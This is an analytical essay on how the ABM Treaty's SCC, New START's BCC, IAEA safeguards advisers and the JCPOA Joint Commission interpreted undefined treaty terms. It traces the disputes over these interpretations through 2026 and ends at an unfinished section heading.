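The US Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) was the most mature of the advanced American systems. Its interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second. If the Army fired it at a target missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres and a top speed of 4.6 kilometres a second, all three numbers would be within the limits, so THAAD would comply and Russia would have no grounds to object under Article VI(a).

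If the target reaches 5.3 kilometres a second, THAAD loses this automatic clearance, but it does not automatically become an ABM system, because the text for slower interceptors defines only compliance, not violation. The parties would have to go back to Article VI(a) and the 1978 criteria, and they might well disagree.

The disputed system was Navy Theater Wide, whose interceptor reportedly flew at just under 4.5 kilometres a second. Firing it at the same 4.6-kilometre-a-second target would respect the limits but would not establish that the system complied with the treaty. The United States had already decided in its own compliance review that the programme was legal. Russia could raise the programme in the SCC, and some Russian observers thought the United States could not deploy such a system until both sides agreed that it complied.

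The Clinton administration answered that Russia had no veto. The text supports this, since it required the parties to consult but not to wait for consent. But the preamble also listed their 1995 principles, which set no numerical threshold for a "realistic threat" or for a proportionate deployment. Russia could argue that interceptors on enough ships would pose a realistic threat to its missiles, or that the number deployed was out of proportion to the theatre missiles the United States faced.

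American critics worried less about a formal veto than about their own officials, whom they expected to "dumb down" new systems to avoid long arguments with the Russians. The Navy's interceptor was already close to the speed of 4.5 kilometres per second given in the annual statements, so a modest improvement would have forced the United States to announce a change of plan and discuss it. Some arms control supporters, by contrast, argued that the ABM Treaty forbade giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile, and that "realistic threat" replaced this ban with a much looser test of whether a whole defence could weaken the other side's deterrent.

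### Why Congress claimed a vote

At the outset, the administration said the talks would "clarify" the ABM Treaty, which would not require the Senate's consent. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995 that no agreement substantively modifying the treaty would bind the United States without that consent, but did not define "substantively".

By 1996 the administration conceded that the rule for slower interceptors was a substantive change, but it still hoped to avoid a two-thirds vote. Officials claimed that Congress had already approved the dividing line in an earlier defence act. The act had described a test that would make a system subject to the treaty, using the same limits on target speed (5 kilometres a second) and range (3,500 kilometres).

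The Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) gave them a legal basis. Congress can override a treaty's effect in domestic law by statute, and the parties can change their international obligations by consent. The department concluded that ordinary majorities in both houses could therefore authorise the President to agree on substantial changes with the treaty partners. It noted that executive agreements had modified American treaties since 1784, when Benjamin Franklin exchanged notes with the French foreign minister.

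Even if that is right, the claim of advance approval was weak. Congress had described a qualifying test but had not approved the ban on space-based interceptors, the exchanges of information or the principles about deployment. The administration dropped the claim in March 1997 and agreed to send the demarcation statements to the Senate.

A separate memorandum on which states would succeed the Soviet Union in the treaty caused a harder fight. It named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which would share the one permitted ABM site. The administration said this preserved the original limits, and that Presidents had traditionally settled questions of succession on their own. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Right to Approve ABM Treaty Changes Must Be Upheld* replied that expanding the treaty from two countries to five "essentially creates a new treaty". Some opponents also feared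 that the new parties would side with Russia when the United States asked for changes.

The critics had a good case on the substance. The memorandum's arrangements were sensible after the Soviet Union broke up, but they went well beyond explaining an unclear term. "National territory" would mean the combined territory of the four successor states, so that Russia could build an early-warning radar in Belarus. Russia could also keep using radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan, which were not joining the treaty, if those countries agreed.

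The Senate won by attaching a condition to its approval of an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Clinton could not bring that agreement into force until he promised to submit the memorandum. He lacked the votes to remove the condition, so he accepted it.

Many of those demanding a Senate vote in 1997 opposed the ABM Treaty itself and wanted a debate on whether to keep it. Some of the treaty's supporters also wanted a vote, because they thought the Senate's constitutional role was at stake. Ten years earlier, Nunn, Levin and Biden had used the Senate's treaty power to protect the treaty.

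Senators and the public had to follow this argument without a published text of the Standing Consultative Commission's most relevant earlier decision, its 1978 agreed statement. In April 2000, the Congressional Research Service still described the details of that statement as classified. The *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* has since become public.

### Why the texts never took effect

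The parties had agreed that both demarcation statements would enter into force together with the succession memorandum, so all three needed Senate approval. Clinton said he would submit them after the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts in long-range nuclear forces, which took years. According to Bunn's *Duma Senate Logjam*, NATO's plan to admit Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary had made the Duma, the lower house, more hostile to arms control with the United States.

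The Russian parliament finally approved START II in April 2000, but on the condition that the United States ratify the 1997 ABM texts before START II took effect. By then Clinton wanted to negotiate further changes to the ABM Treaty to permit a limited defence of American territory, and he never sent the 1997 texts to the Senate. President George W. Bush had no interest in preserving the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 he gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

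The SCC had produced numbers that both governments could accept. But the governments linked those numbers to the succession memorandum, and the memorandum to START II, which gave opponents in either legislature several ways to keep the numbers from taking effect.

### Where interpretation ends

Article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application, and any later practice that establishes their agreement on its meaning. The United States never ratified the convention, but the Department of Justice has described it as frequently cited evidence of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

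The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, explained these rules in its 2018 conclusions. The parties need a common understanding that they know of and accept, though it does not have to be legally binding. A decision by a meeting of the parties can count if it expresses their agreement in substance, whatever its form. When parties agree on how to apply a treaty, they are presumed to have meant to interpret it, not amend it. The Commission added that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone.

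By these standards, the SCC's 1978 statement was an interpretation because it gave an agreed meaning to an undefined phrase. Reagan's 1985 rereading was not an agreed interpretation because the other party rejected it. The 1997 texts are harder to classify. The rule for slower interceptors applies the words of Article VI(a), and the presumption would favour calling it an interpretation. But the article forbids giving a system a *capability*, and a system that had one could still be allowed under the rule.

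The ban on space-based theatre interceptors looks more like a new obligation. The administration argued that the treaty already banned them in effect, because nobody could tell them apart from space-based ABM interceptors. In *The New International Law Makers*, Wiersema (2023) argues that consensus decisions by meetings of the parties to environmental treaties matter because they are closely tied to existing obligations, not because they create stand-alone rules. The rule for slower interceptors is closely tied to an existing obligation, and the space ban less so. The memorandum is the hardest to describe as interpretation, because it changed who the parties were.

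However, whether a change is called a clarification or an amendment matters less when the governments agree to it. Koplow (1992) wrote in *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment*, in a passage quoted by the Department of Justice, that states may generally alter their treaty commitments "to any extent, at any time, and in any manner", provided they are reasonably clear about what they are doing and agree to the result, or at least acquiesce in it. If all five governments had accepted the 1997 texts as binding, no rule of international law would have prevented the change.

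The US Constitution set the stricter limit. A text that international lawyers would accept as an interpretation could still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, especially if it departed from what officials had told senators when they approved the treaty. In an article on changing arms control agreements without Senate approval, Koplow warned that the issue would be the next serious fight between the President and Congress over foreign policy. Two years later, Congress passed its first restriction on the demarcation talks.

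Negotiators can reduce this risk by writing the commission's powers into the treaty, so that the legislature approves them with the treaty. The ABM Treaty did this for the SCC's rules of procedure, which Article XIII let the parties amend. When the five governments signed new regulations for an enlarged SCC in 1997, some critics called that a substantive change as well. The Congressional Research Service thought it probably was not, because the Senate had accepted the possibility of such changes in 1972. New START later gave its commission a similar power over technical changes that did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

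## New START's commission: agreements on method, a dispute over conversions, and suspension

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A Protocol and its annexes contain most of the rules for counting, inspecting and converting these weapons. The negotiators expected some of those rules to need adjusting and let the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) adjust them without a new ratification.

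The BCC used this power successfully, mainly for small technical matters. It did not settle Russia's complaint that the United States had improperly removed about a hundred launchers and bombers from the count. It stopped meeting more than four years before the treaty expired.

### What the BCC could decide

The ABM Treaty had mostly told the SCC to "consider" things. Part Six of the New START Protocol used stronger verbs. The BCC could:

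- resolve questions about compliance
- agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness
- discuss the features that distinguish certain other missiles and launchers from those the treaty limited
- discuss the exchange of telemetry every year
- resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic offensive arm

Like the SCC, though, the commission could "resolve" a question only if both governments agreed on the answer. It was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

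The BCC's most unusual power came from Article XV of the treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The first paragraph requires the parties to ratify amendments, but under the second, they agree in the BCC on any necessary changes to the Protocol or its annexes that "do not affect substantive rights or obligations". This power does not extend to the treaty itself, which contains the three main limits.

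The drafters did not define "substantive", just as Congress had not defined "substantively" in the demarcation dispute, so the two delegations had to judge whether a change was substantive. But this time the Senate had approved the rule along with the treaty, by 71 to 26, so a senator who disliked a particular change could object only that it was too important for the BCC to decide.

Some critics worried that the BCC might take up missile defence, as the SCC had. Ford (2010), in *“New START” and Missile Defense*, called the two subjects "perhaps" related. The critics had some reason to worry, because the third item in the list above refers to a treaty article that covers missile-defence interceptors. However, none of the eight agreements the BCC reached between 2012 and 2017 concerns missile defence.

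### The precedent in START I

The negotiators took much of this from START I. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) could also agree on measures to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness and could change the treaty's protocols if the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

The JCIC started interpreting START I three years before the treaty took effect. One article referred to "designations for parking sites", the places where trains carrying missile launchers would stand, and said they were in an annex to another document. The first text in the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, dated 19 December 1991, records the parties' agreement on what this reference meant. The answer did not affect any party's forces, but an inspector or analyst using the treaty would have needed it.

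The JCIC also adapted its own rules after the Soviet Union broke up. Its first agreement, in October 1992, let the United States call a special session about Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia or Ukraine, and let any of them call one about the United States. The agreement caused far less trouble than the SCC's memorandum on succession did five years later. A separate protocol, which the Senate had approved, had already made all four countries parties to START I, so the JCIC only had to change how the parties met.

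New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) issued *Joint Statement Number 1* (2011) two months after the treaty entered into force. In it, the delegations recorded a "mutual understanding" of a four-hour period in the rules on when an inspection team would arrive.

### Agreements on telemetry and inspection equipment

New START required each side to give the other telemetry from some of its missile launches. The Protocol and an annex set out the general duty but left several practical questions open. In 2012, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) reached agreements that answered three of these questions and one about inspections. The US Department of Defense has published the agreements, starting with the BCC's *Agreement Number 1* (2012).

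| Agreement | What the treaty left open | What the BCC fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, February 2012 | How to demonstrate the recordings and playback equipment | What the host must show, explain and hand over |
| No. 2, February 2012 | How much of a flight the data must cover | A starting event and three possible end points |
| No. 3, September 2012 | Which playback equipment each side could buy | A list of named models and accessories |
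| No. 4, September 2012 | How inspectors could tell whether anyone had opened their stored equipment | Rules for the use of seals and the devices that check them |

Agreement No. 1 dealt with the risk that a government might hand over recordings the other side could not read. At a demonstration, the host had to show every type of recording it would supply, using either real telemetry or data with the same characteristics. It also had to operate the playback equipment in front of the visitors, answer their questions and let them take the sample recordings home. If anything was still unclear, the parties would take it to the BCC.

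Agreement No. 2 is closer to a definition. It required telemetry to start when the first-stage motor ignited. In a normal flight, telemetry had to continue until the end of the command that separated the missile's final stage from the mechanism that dispenses the warheads, or from the first of any other objects the missile was delivering. The exchange therefore covered the missile's powered flight but not the later release of the warheads.

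The BCC also provided for failed tests. If a missile stopped responding to control signals, the duty to share telemetry ended one second later, or when the telemetry signal disappeared along with control, whichever came first. If a missile went out of control 90 seconds after ignition but kept transmitting, the government that launched it had to share 91 seconds of data. Without this rule, the other side could have asked for everything transmitted until impact, and the two governments might have argued about whether the last part was useful.

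Agreement No. 3 is so detailed that its annex on the American equipment lists a keyboard, a mouse and two interface cables. Agreement No. 4 dealt with whether inspectors could trust the radiation detectors they left in sealed containers on the other side's territory. Inspectors could bring devices to check the seals for tampering, but only to the point of entry, not to the inspection site. The devices had to be models that both sides could buy commercially. The host had thirty days to accept or refuse them and had to explain any refusal.

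Two years later the BCC set a numerical test for a vague standard. During inspections of Trident II missiles, American crews hid the warheads under a cover so that Russian inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The Russians wanted to know that the crew had installed the cover in the same manner as at a demonstration in 2005. Under Agreement No. 5, of February 2014, the Americans would measure twice from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

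This worked because the parties already agreed on the cover's correct position, which both had seen, and needed only a way to recognise it again.

### One launch a year

The treaty left the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) to decide how many launches the parties would share telemetry on. It required both sides to share data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, but set no useful minimum. In February 2012 the BCC chose one launch per side from the previous year. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* has a version for each year from 2012 to 2019, and the number is one in all of them.

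The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet with roots in the Heritage Foundation, complained after the first decision that American negotiators had given in to Russia again. It argued that New START had already reduced telemetry sharing from a means of verification to a gesture of transparency, and that sharing data on only one launch removed much of its remaining value.

The complaint was right about the number. One is the smallest possible exchange, and the next seven decisions suggest that the first did set a precedent, as The Daily Signal feared. But the Americans did not need the data to check compliance. Under SALT II and START I, analysts used telemetry to work out a missile's throw-weight, which those treaties limited. New START had no such limit. It also allowed new types of missile, so neither side had to establish whether a missile was really new, a question that had arisen over the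 SS-25 in the 1980s. With more telemetry, each side would have learned more about the other's missiles, but this would not have settled any question under the treaty.

Another weakness of the yearly decision was that the parties had set no default number of launches in case the BCC did not meet. Agreement No. 2 was to last as long as the treaty, but the parties had to agree on the number each year.

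### Changing the Protocol without ratification

The BCC based Agreements 3, 4 and 5 on its power to adopt additional measures. For the next three it used Article XV.

Agreement No. 6, of October 2015, is the clearest case because it replaced a sentence of the Protocol. The new sentence gave the parties 120 days from the start of each year to discuss telemetry. They had made their first four yearly decisions in February, and they made the next four in April. Neither legislature had to vote on the new deadline, and it is hard to see what either would have gained from a vote.

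Agreement No. 7, of April 2017, changed the list of American radiation detectors that inspectors used to measure neutrons, and added rules for handling the equipment. Both sides could put their own seals on the carrying cases. If the host found that a detector could measure any radiation other than neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country. This gave the host a new ground for rejecting equipment, but the BCC evidently did not consider it a change to substantive rights, perhaps because the inspectors kept the right to measure neutrons, the only measurement they were supposed to make.

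The limits on weapons were due to take effect on 5 February 2018, but the parties normally exchanged data for periods ending in February and August, so their regular figures would not have matched the deadline. In Agreement No. 8, of October 2017, the BCC divided the reporting period at 5 February and gave each side thirty days to report. The two governments then had exact figures for that day, but they did not agree on what the American figures should include.

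### Russia's complaint about the American conversions

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records that both parties met the limits on time. On the day of the deadline, the Russian foreign ministry disputed that the United States had done so. It said the United States had reached its total partly by converting Trident II launchers and B-52H bombers in a way that did not let Russia confirm that the launchers could no longer fire submarine-launched missiles and the bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons.

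A government could remove a weapon from the count by destroying or converting it under the procedures in Part Three of the Protocol. Conversion had to leave a submarine's missile tube incapable of launching a ballistic missile, or a bomber incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. The other side could inspect the result.

Russia objected to three groups of American weapons:

- 56 Trident II launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines
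- 41 B-52H bombers
- four missile silos that the United States had relabelled as training silos, a category that Russia said the treaty did not contain

The disputed launchers and bombers total 101. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so Russia's count would have put it at 901. The disputed weapons mattered much less for the other two limits. The tubes were empty, so they added no deployed missiles, and the United States had declared only 652 deployed missiles and bombers. Adding all 41 disputed bombers would have raised this to 693, still below the limit of 700.

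The US Navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push missiles out of the submarines' tubes and bolted the hatches shut. The US Air Force removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons on the bombers, along with related equipment. The United States said these changes made the weapons incapable of their former use, as the treaty required, and that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent. Russia worried that crews could put the parts back.

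The Americans had the better reading on permanence. "Incapable" describes a weapon's present condition, and a tube with no means of ejecting a missile cannot launch one. But a weapon that needs only a replacement part is also incapable until somebody installs the part, and Russia could reasonably argue that the treaty must have meant more than that. "Incapable" does not specify how much work a reversal must take. The SCC's 1974 dismantling procedures had set a minimum, based on the time needed to build a new launcher. A similar rule for conversions would have given the BCC a question of shipyard time and cost, which engineers from both sides could have examined.

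Russia's complaint was also about confirmation, because its inspectors could see a bolted hatch but could not tell from it how quickly the Navy could undo the work. The Americans had a reason not to explain their submarines and bombers in more detail than the treaty required, as the need to protect secrets had also limited what they said in the SCC's dispute over encrypted telemetry.

The two governments discussed the conversions in the BCC for years without reaching a published agreement. They kept their talks confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the technical solutions each side proposed. In December 2019 President Putin offered to extend New START without preconditions, and in February 2021 the two countries extended it for five years without having resolved the dispute. Russia evidently did not think the 101 weapons were important enough to justify giving up the treaty, but it repeated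 the complaint in 2023 when it explained why it was suspending its participation.

In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress set aside $62 million to convert submarine tubes so that they could hold additional missiles. The money was unavailable before March 2026, which suggests that Congress intended to wait until the limits had expired. The funding supports Russia's view that the United States could reverse the conversions, but it does not show that the tubes could have launched missiles while the treaty was in force.

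### How the BCC stopped meeting

The parties halted inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. The BCC held its last session in October 2021. By the summer of 2022 the United States wanted to restart inspections, but in August Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for Russian inspectors to reach the United States than for American inspectors to reach Russia.

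The BCC was suited to this problem because it had spent years on the details of inspectors' arrivals and equipment. The two governments scheduled a session in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December 2022. Russia postponed it the day before it was due to start and did not propose a new date. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited the situation in Ukraine and said the Americans wanted to discuss only inspections, while Russia had other priorities.

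The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) counted Russia's failure to convene the BCC as a violation, alongside its refusal of inspections. A party would normally take a suspected violation to the BCC, but because Russia refused to attend, the United States could only report the violation to Congress and protest through other channels.

Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. Siasat's *Russia, US agree nuclear arms talks need to start soon* reports that he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin added that Russia was not withdrawing and would respect the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". New START allowed a party to withdraw but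 had no clause for keeping the limits while dropping inspections, data exchanges and the BCC.

Russia did not provide the data due that March. The United States then stopped reporting the status and location of its own missiles, though Inside Defense reported that it would still give notice of test launches. It also stopped supplying telemetry. The State Department argued that the treaty required an exchange only on a number of launches agreed each year, and that because Russia had refused to meet in the BCC to agree on that number, the United States had no duty to supply telemetry on its own.

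That reading of the text is sound, and it means either government could have ended the telemetry exchange at any time by staying away from the BCC. An annual default of one launch, which both sides had accepted each year from 2012 to 2019, would have kept a clear duty in force. Russia would probably have ignored that duty after 2023, but it would then have been violating it as well as refusing to meet.

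The BCC stopped working because Russia no longer wanted ordinary arms control relations with a government that was arming Ukraine, and no procedure in Part Six could change that. The conversion dispute did not cause the breakdown, since Russia had tolerated it for five years and extended the treaty while it was unresolved.

### After the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept and called for a better treaty, which he wanted China to join. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to start talks soon. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said an informal six-month extension of the limits was "hard to imagine".

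The BCC had no role after that date. The first seven of its eight agreements were to remain in force only as long as the treaty did, and the eighth had already served its purpose in 2018.

On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021. This can reduce the risk of an accidental clash, but it has no agreed limits to interpret. Later in February, an American official met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva. TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* quoted the official as saying that Washington would not restrict itself to "a particular format".

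These meetings did not become a regular forum. On 20 October 2026 Ryabkov said that there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports him saying that senior officials were meeting only on the margins of international events. He expected any further consultations to be among the five recognised nuclear powers, under France's chairmanship.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Asked about the prospects the next day, Ryabkov called their declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States soon, with or without China, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит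 оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

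## Nuclear safeguards: how "significant quantity" got a number, and the Iran deal's Joint Commission

In the SCC and the BCC, the governments whose weapons the treaties limited wrote the definitions. Governments have also tried two other arrangements for nuclear agreements. In the 1970s a group of experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, numbers for undefined terms in its inspection agreements. In 2015 Iran, six other countries and the European Union set up a Joint Commission, which later had to decide what counted as enriched uranium.

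### Who filled the gaps in the model agreement

Countries that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and accept IAEA inspections known as safeguards. The IAEA bases its agreements with them on a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28, as quoted in an IAEA bulletin, sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes. The model text gives no figure for "significant" or "timely", and an inspector needs both to decide how often to visit a plant and how carefully to measure its plutonium.

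Before it ratified the NPT, Japan pressed for a group of experts to fill such gaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group* (1980) is the partly released transcript of a 1977 talk by the group's American member. Bennett said the drafters had left technical terms open because so many countries were involved. He traced the idea of an expert committee to a paper from about 1973 by R. Imai, who later joined the group. He thought Japan mainly wanted assurance that the IAEA would not treat it differently from other countries.

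The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) first met in December 1975. Japan had wanted it to report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, where member governments are represented, but the Director General objected, and the group advised him instead. Its ten or so members served two-year terms as individuals, with their governments' consent. They met in private for a week twice a year. They brought no advisers, and the national missions in Vienna could not attend.

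The members were only partly independent. The US Department of Energy paid Bennett's salary, and he met regularly with American officials to learn the government's position, though he did not consider himself bound by it.

The IAEA's staff wanted SAGSI to start by setting figures for the undefined terms. But the members first worked on a report about how well safeguards were working, because many of them thought the agency had to account for its performance before anyone could improve it. They submitted the figures in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

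The IAEA used the figures as goals for its inspectors, so no government had to renegotiate its agreement. It helped that the figures did not determine whether a country had violated that agreement. A country may not divert even one kilogram of plutonium to a weapon, and the "significant quantity" of eight kilograms affects only how inspectors plan their work. Governments would probably have fought much harder over a number that could put them in violation.

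### The quantities and the detection times

The IAEA currently defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). This amount allows for losses during processing and differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

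The IAEA's 2001 glossary defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. The agency derived its detection time goals from "conversion time", an estimate of how long a country would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the country has already built its workshops, practised the process and made the bomb's other components. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

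| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

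Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 would need further enrichment before a country could use it in a practical bomb, which is why the quantity is larger and the time is longer.

A small increase in enrichment can make the inspectors' job much more demanding. If a plant holds 300 kilograms of fresh uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, the uranium contains 59.25 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 0.79 of a significant quantity, and the agency aims to detect a diversion within a year. If the plant enriches the uranium to 20 percent, the same mass contains 60 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 2.4 significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect a diversion within a month.

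Meeting the goals also would not guarantee other countries time to intervene. A well-prepared government could turn diverted plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, and inspectors who met their one-month goal might not discover the diversion until almost three weeks later. Monthly checks could still deter a government that did not want to be caught.

### Are the quantities too high?

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for cutting the quantities about eightfold, which would reduce the figure for plutonium from eight kilograms to about one. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms, so critics can show that eight is high without relying on exotic designs. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses four kilograms, based on different assumptions about the adversary.

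The agency can answer that its figure allows for processing losses and is a planning value, not an estimate of the least plutonium that could explode. Moore corrects people who call it a minimum. But this defence is only partial, because the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a weapon "cannot be excluded". If a country could build a weapon with four or six kilograms, that possibility cannot be excluded when it has seven, which is still below the agency's figure.

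A stronger reason for keeping the figure is cost. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium quantity would require inspections about twice as often. The estimate is rough because conversion time also affects the schedule, but a lower figure would still mean more work for an agency he calls chronically underfunded. Member states would have to pay for that work, so correcting the figure becomes a political argument about budgets.

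The IAEA has not revised the main quantities. Moore quotes the physicist Ed Lyman as saying that the uranium values in the agency's first glossary, of 1980, remain the basis for its goals. The agency has been more flexible about detection times, which it can lengthen in countries where broader inspection powers have let it conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

### The Joint Commission's members and powers

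The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Its Joint Commission had eight seats, held by China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Iran and the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the work.

*Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), sets out the commission's rules. It gave the commission more specific jobs than the SCC had, such as approving new types of centrifuge for mechanical testing. The commission could also "consult and provide guidance" on other implementation matters, and it used this general power for its decisions on uranium.

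The commission met quarterly, and within a week if any participant asked. Most decisions required consensus, which gave Iran and every other participant a veto. But five votes could settle a dispute about inspectors' access to suspicious sites, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

The Iran deal also set a default for when another country wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment. A working group had 30 working days to consider the sale, and if no member objected by then, the group recommended that the UN Security Council approve it. A member that wanted to block a sale therefore had to object in time. New START's telemetry exchange had no such default.

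### Which uranium counted toward 300 kilograms

The JCPOA limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". The uranium could contain no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235. Despite these exact figures, the parties had not said whether hard-to-extract uranium left in waste and pipes after enrichment and processing would count toward the 300 kilograms.

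They had dealt with a similar question about reactor fuel. Fuel made in Iran would not count if the commission's technical working group agreed that it "cannot be readily reconverted" into hexafluoride, for example because of impurities. This rule covered fuel and its intermediate products, but not waste.

The commission began deciding doubtful cases before the limits took effect on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. In December the Joint Commission (2015) approved an Iranian plan to send abroad partly made fuel plates and other material containing uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, with provision for their later return. It called the decision "a common understanding of the scope of the relevant commitments". The SALT negotiators had used a similar label for some of their side texts.

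In further documents dated 6 January, the commission did not count existing solid waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium toward the stockpile if it was "deemed unrecoverable", according to a passage quoted by Press TV (2016), an Iranian state broadcaster. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that Iran had more than 100 kilograms of solid or liquid waste containing such uranium when it concluded the deal. That figure is for the waste, so it does not show how much uranium the commission left out.

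### The charge of secret exemptions

The public learned of these decisions from critics. On 1 September 2016, Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, wrote that the commission had secretly exempted Iran from several limits, citing officials they did not name. One official told them that some Iranian facilities would otherwise have missed the terms on Implementation Day. Besides the waste, they listed:

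- some nearly 20 percent enriched uranium in laboratory contamination
- 19 oversized hot cells, shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, which could be misused to separate small amounts of plutonium
- heavy water, a reactor material, that Iran kept under its control in Oman while producing more at home, despite a limit of 130 tonnes

The State Department (2016) responded that day through its spokesman, John Kirby. He said the commission had not loosened any commitment, that the deal made the commission's work confidential, and that the administration had briefed Congress. He said the 300-kilogram limit applied to "usable" uranium that Iran could enrich further. A reporter read him the provision and pointed out that it did not contain the word "usable". Kirby said the commission could not change the text, and he would not say whether it had granted "exemptions".

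Kirby was right about confidentiality and about the hot cells, since the deal expressly allowed larger ones with the commission's approval. His answer on uranium was weaker. The written limit covered uranium in different chemical forms and did not exempt waste, so the commission had in effect added the condition that the uranium be "usable." The addition was still reasonable, because it applied to waste an idea the parties had already accepted for reactor fuel. Uranium posed less danger if Iran could not readily turn it back into hexafluoride.

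It is harder to judge whether the Joint Commission applied the idea carefully. In their follow-up, *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, Albright and Stricker allowed that Kirby's argument might be defensible but asked who had judged the uranium unusable, and how. They had earlier warned that a government rushing to build a bomb might find the uranium worth recovering. A former IAEA official estimated for them that the exempted uranium could exceed 100 kilograms, though they called the estimate preliminary. They also worried about precedent, since Iran was already seeking further exclusions.

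The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* took a middle position, arguing that the reported exemptions looked minor but that the Joint Commission could later approve more important ones without the public knowing. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence then available. The administration could probably have defended the waste decision on its merits, but keeping the text private made a modest technical ruling look like a concession.

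The participants changed course in December, when the IAEA, at the EU's request, circulated eight documents from the commission. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) lists them. The EU's covering letter described them as "merely providing clarifications", according to VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*.

### A test for "unrecoverable"

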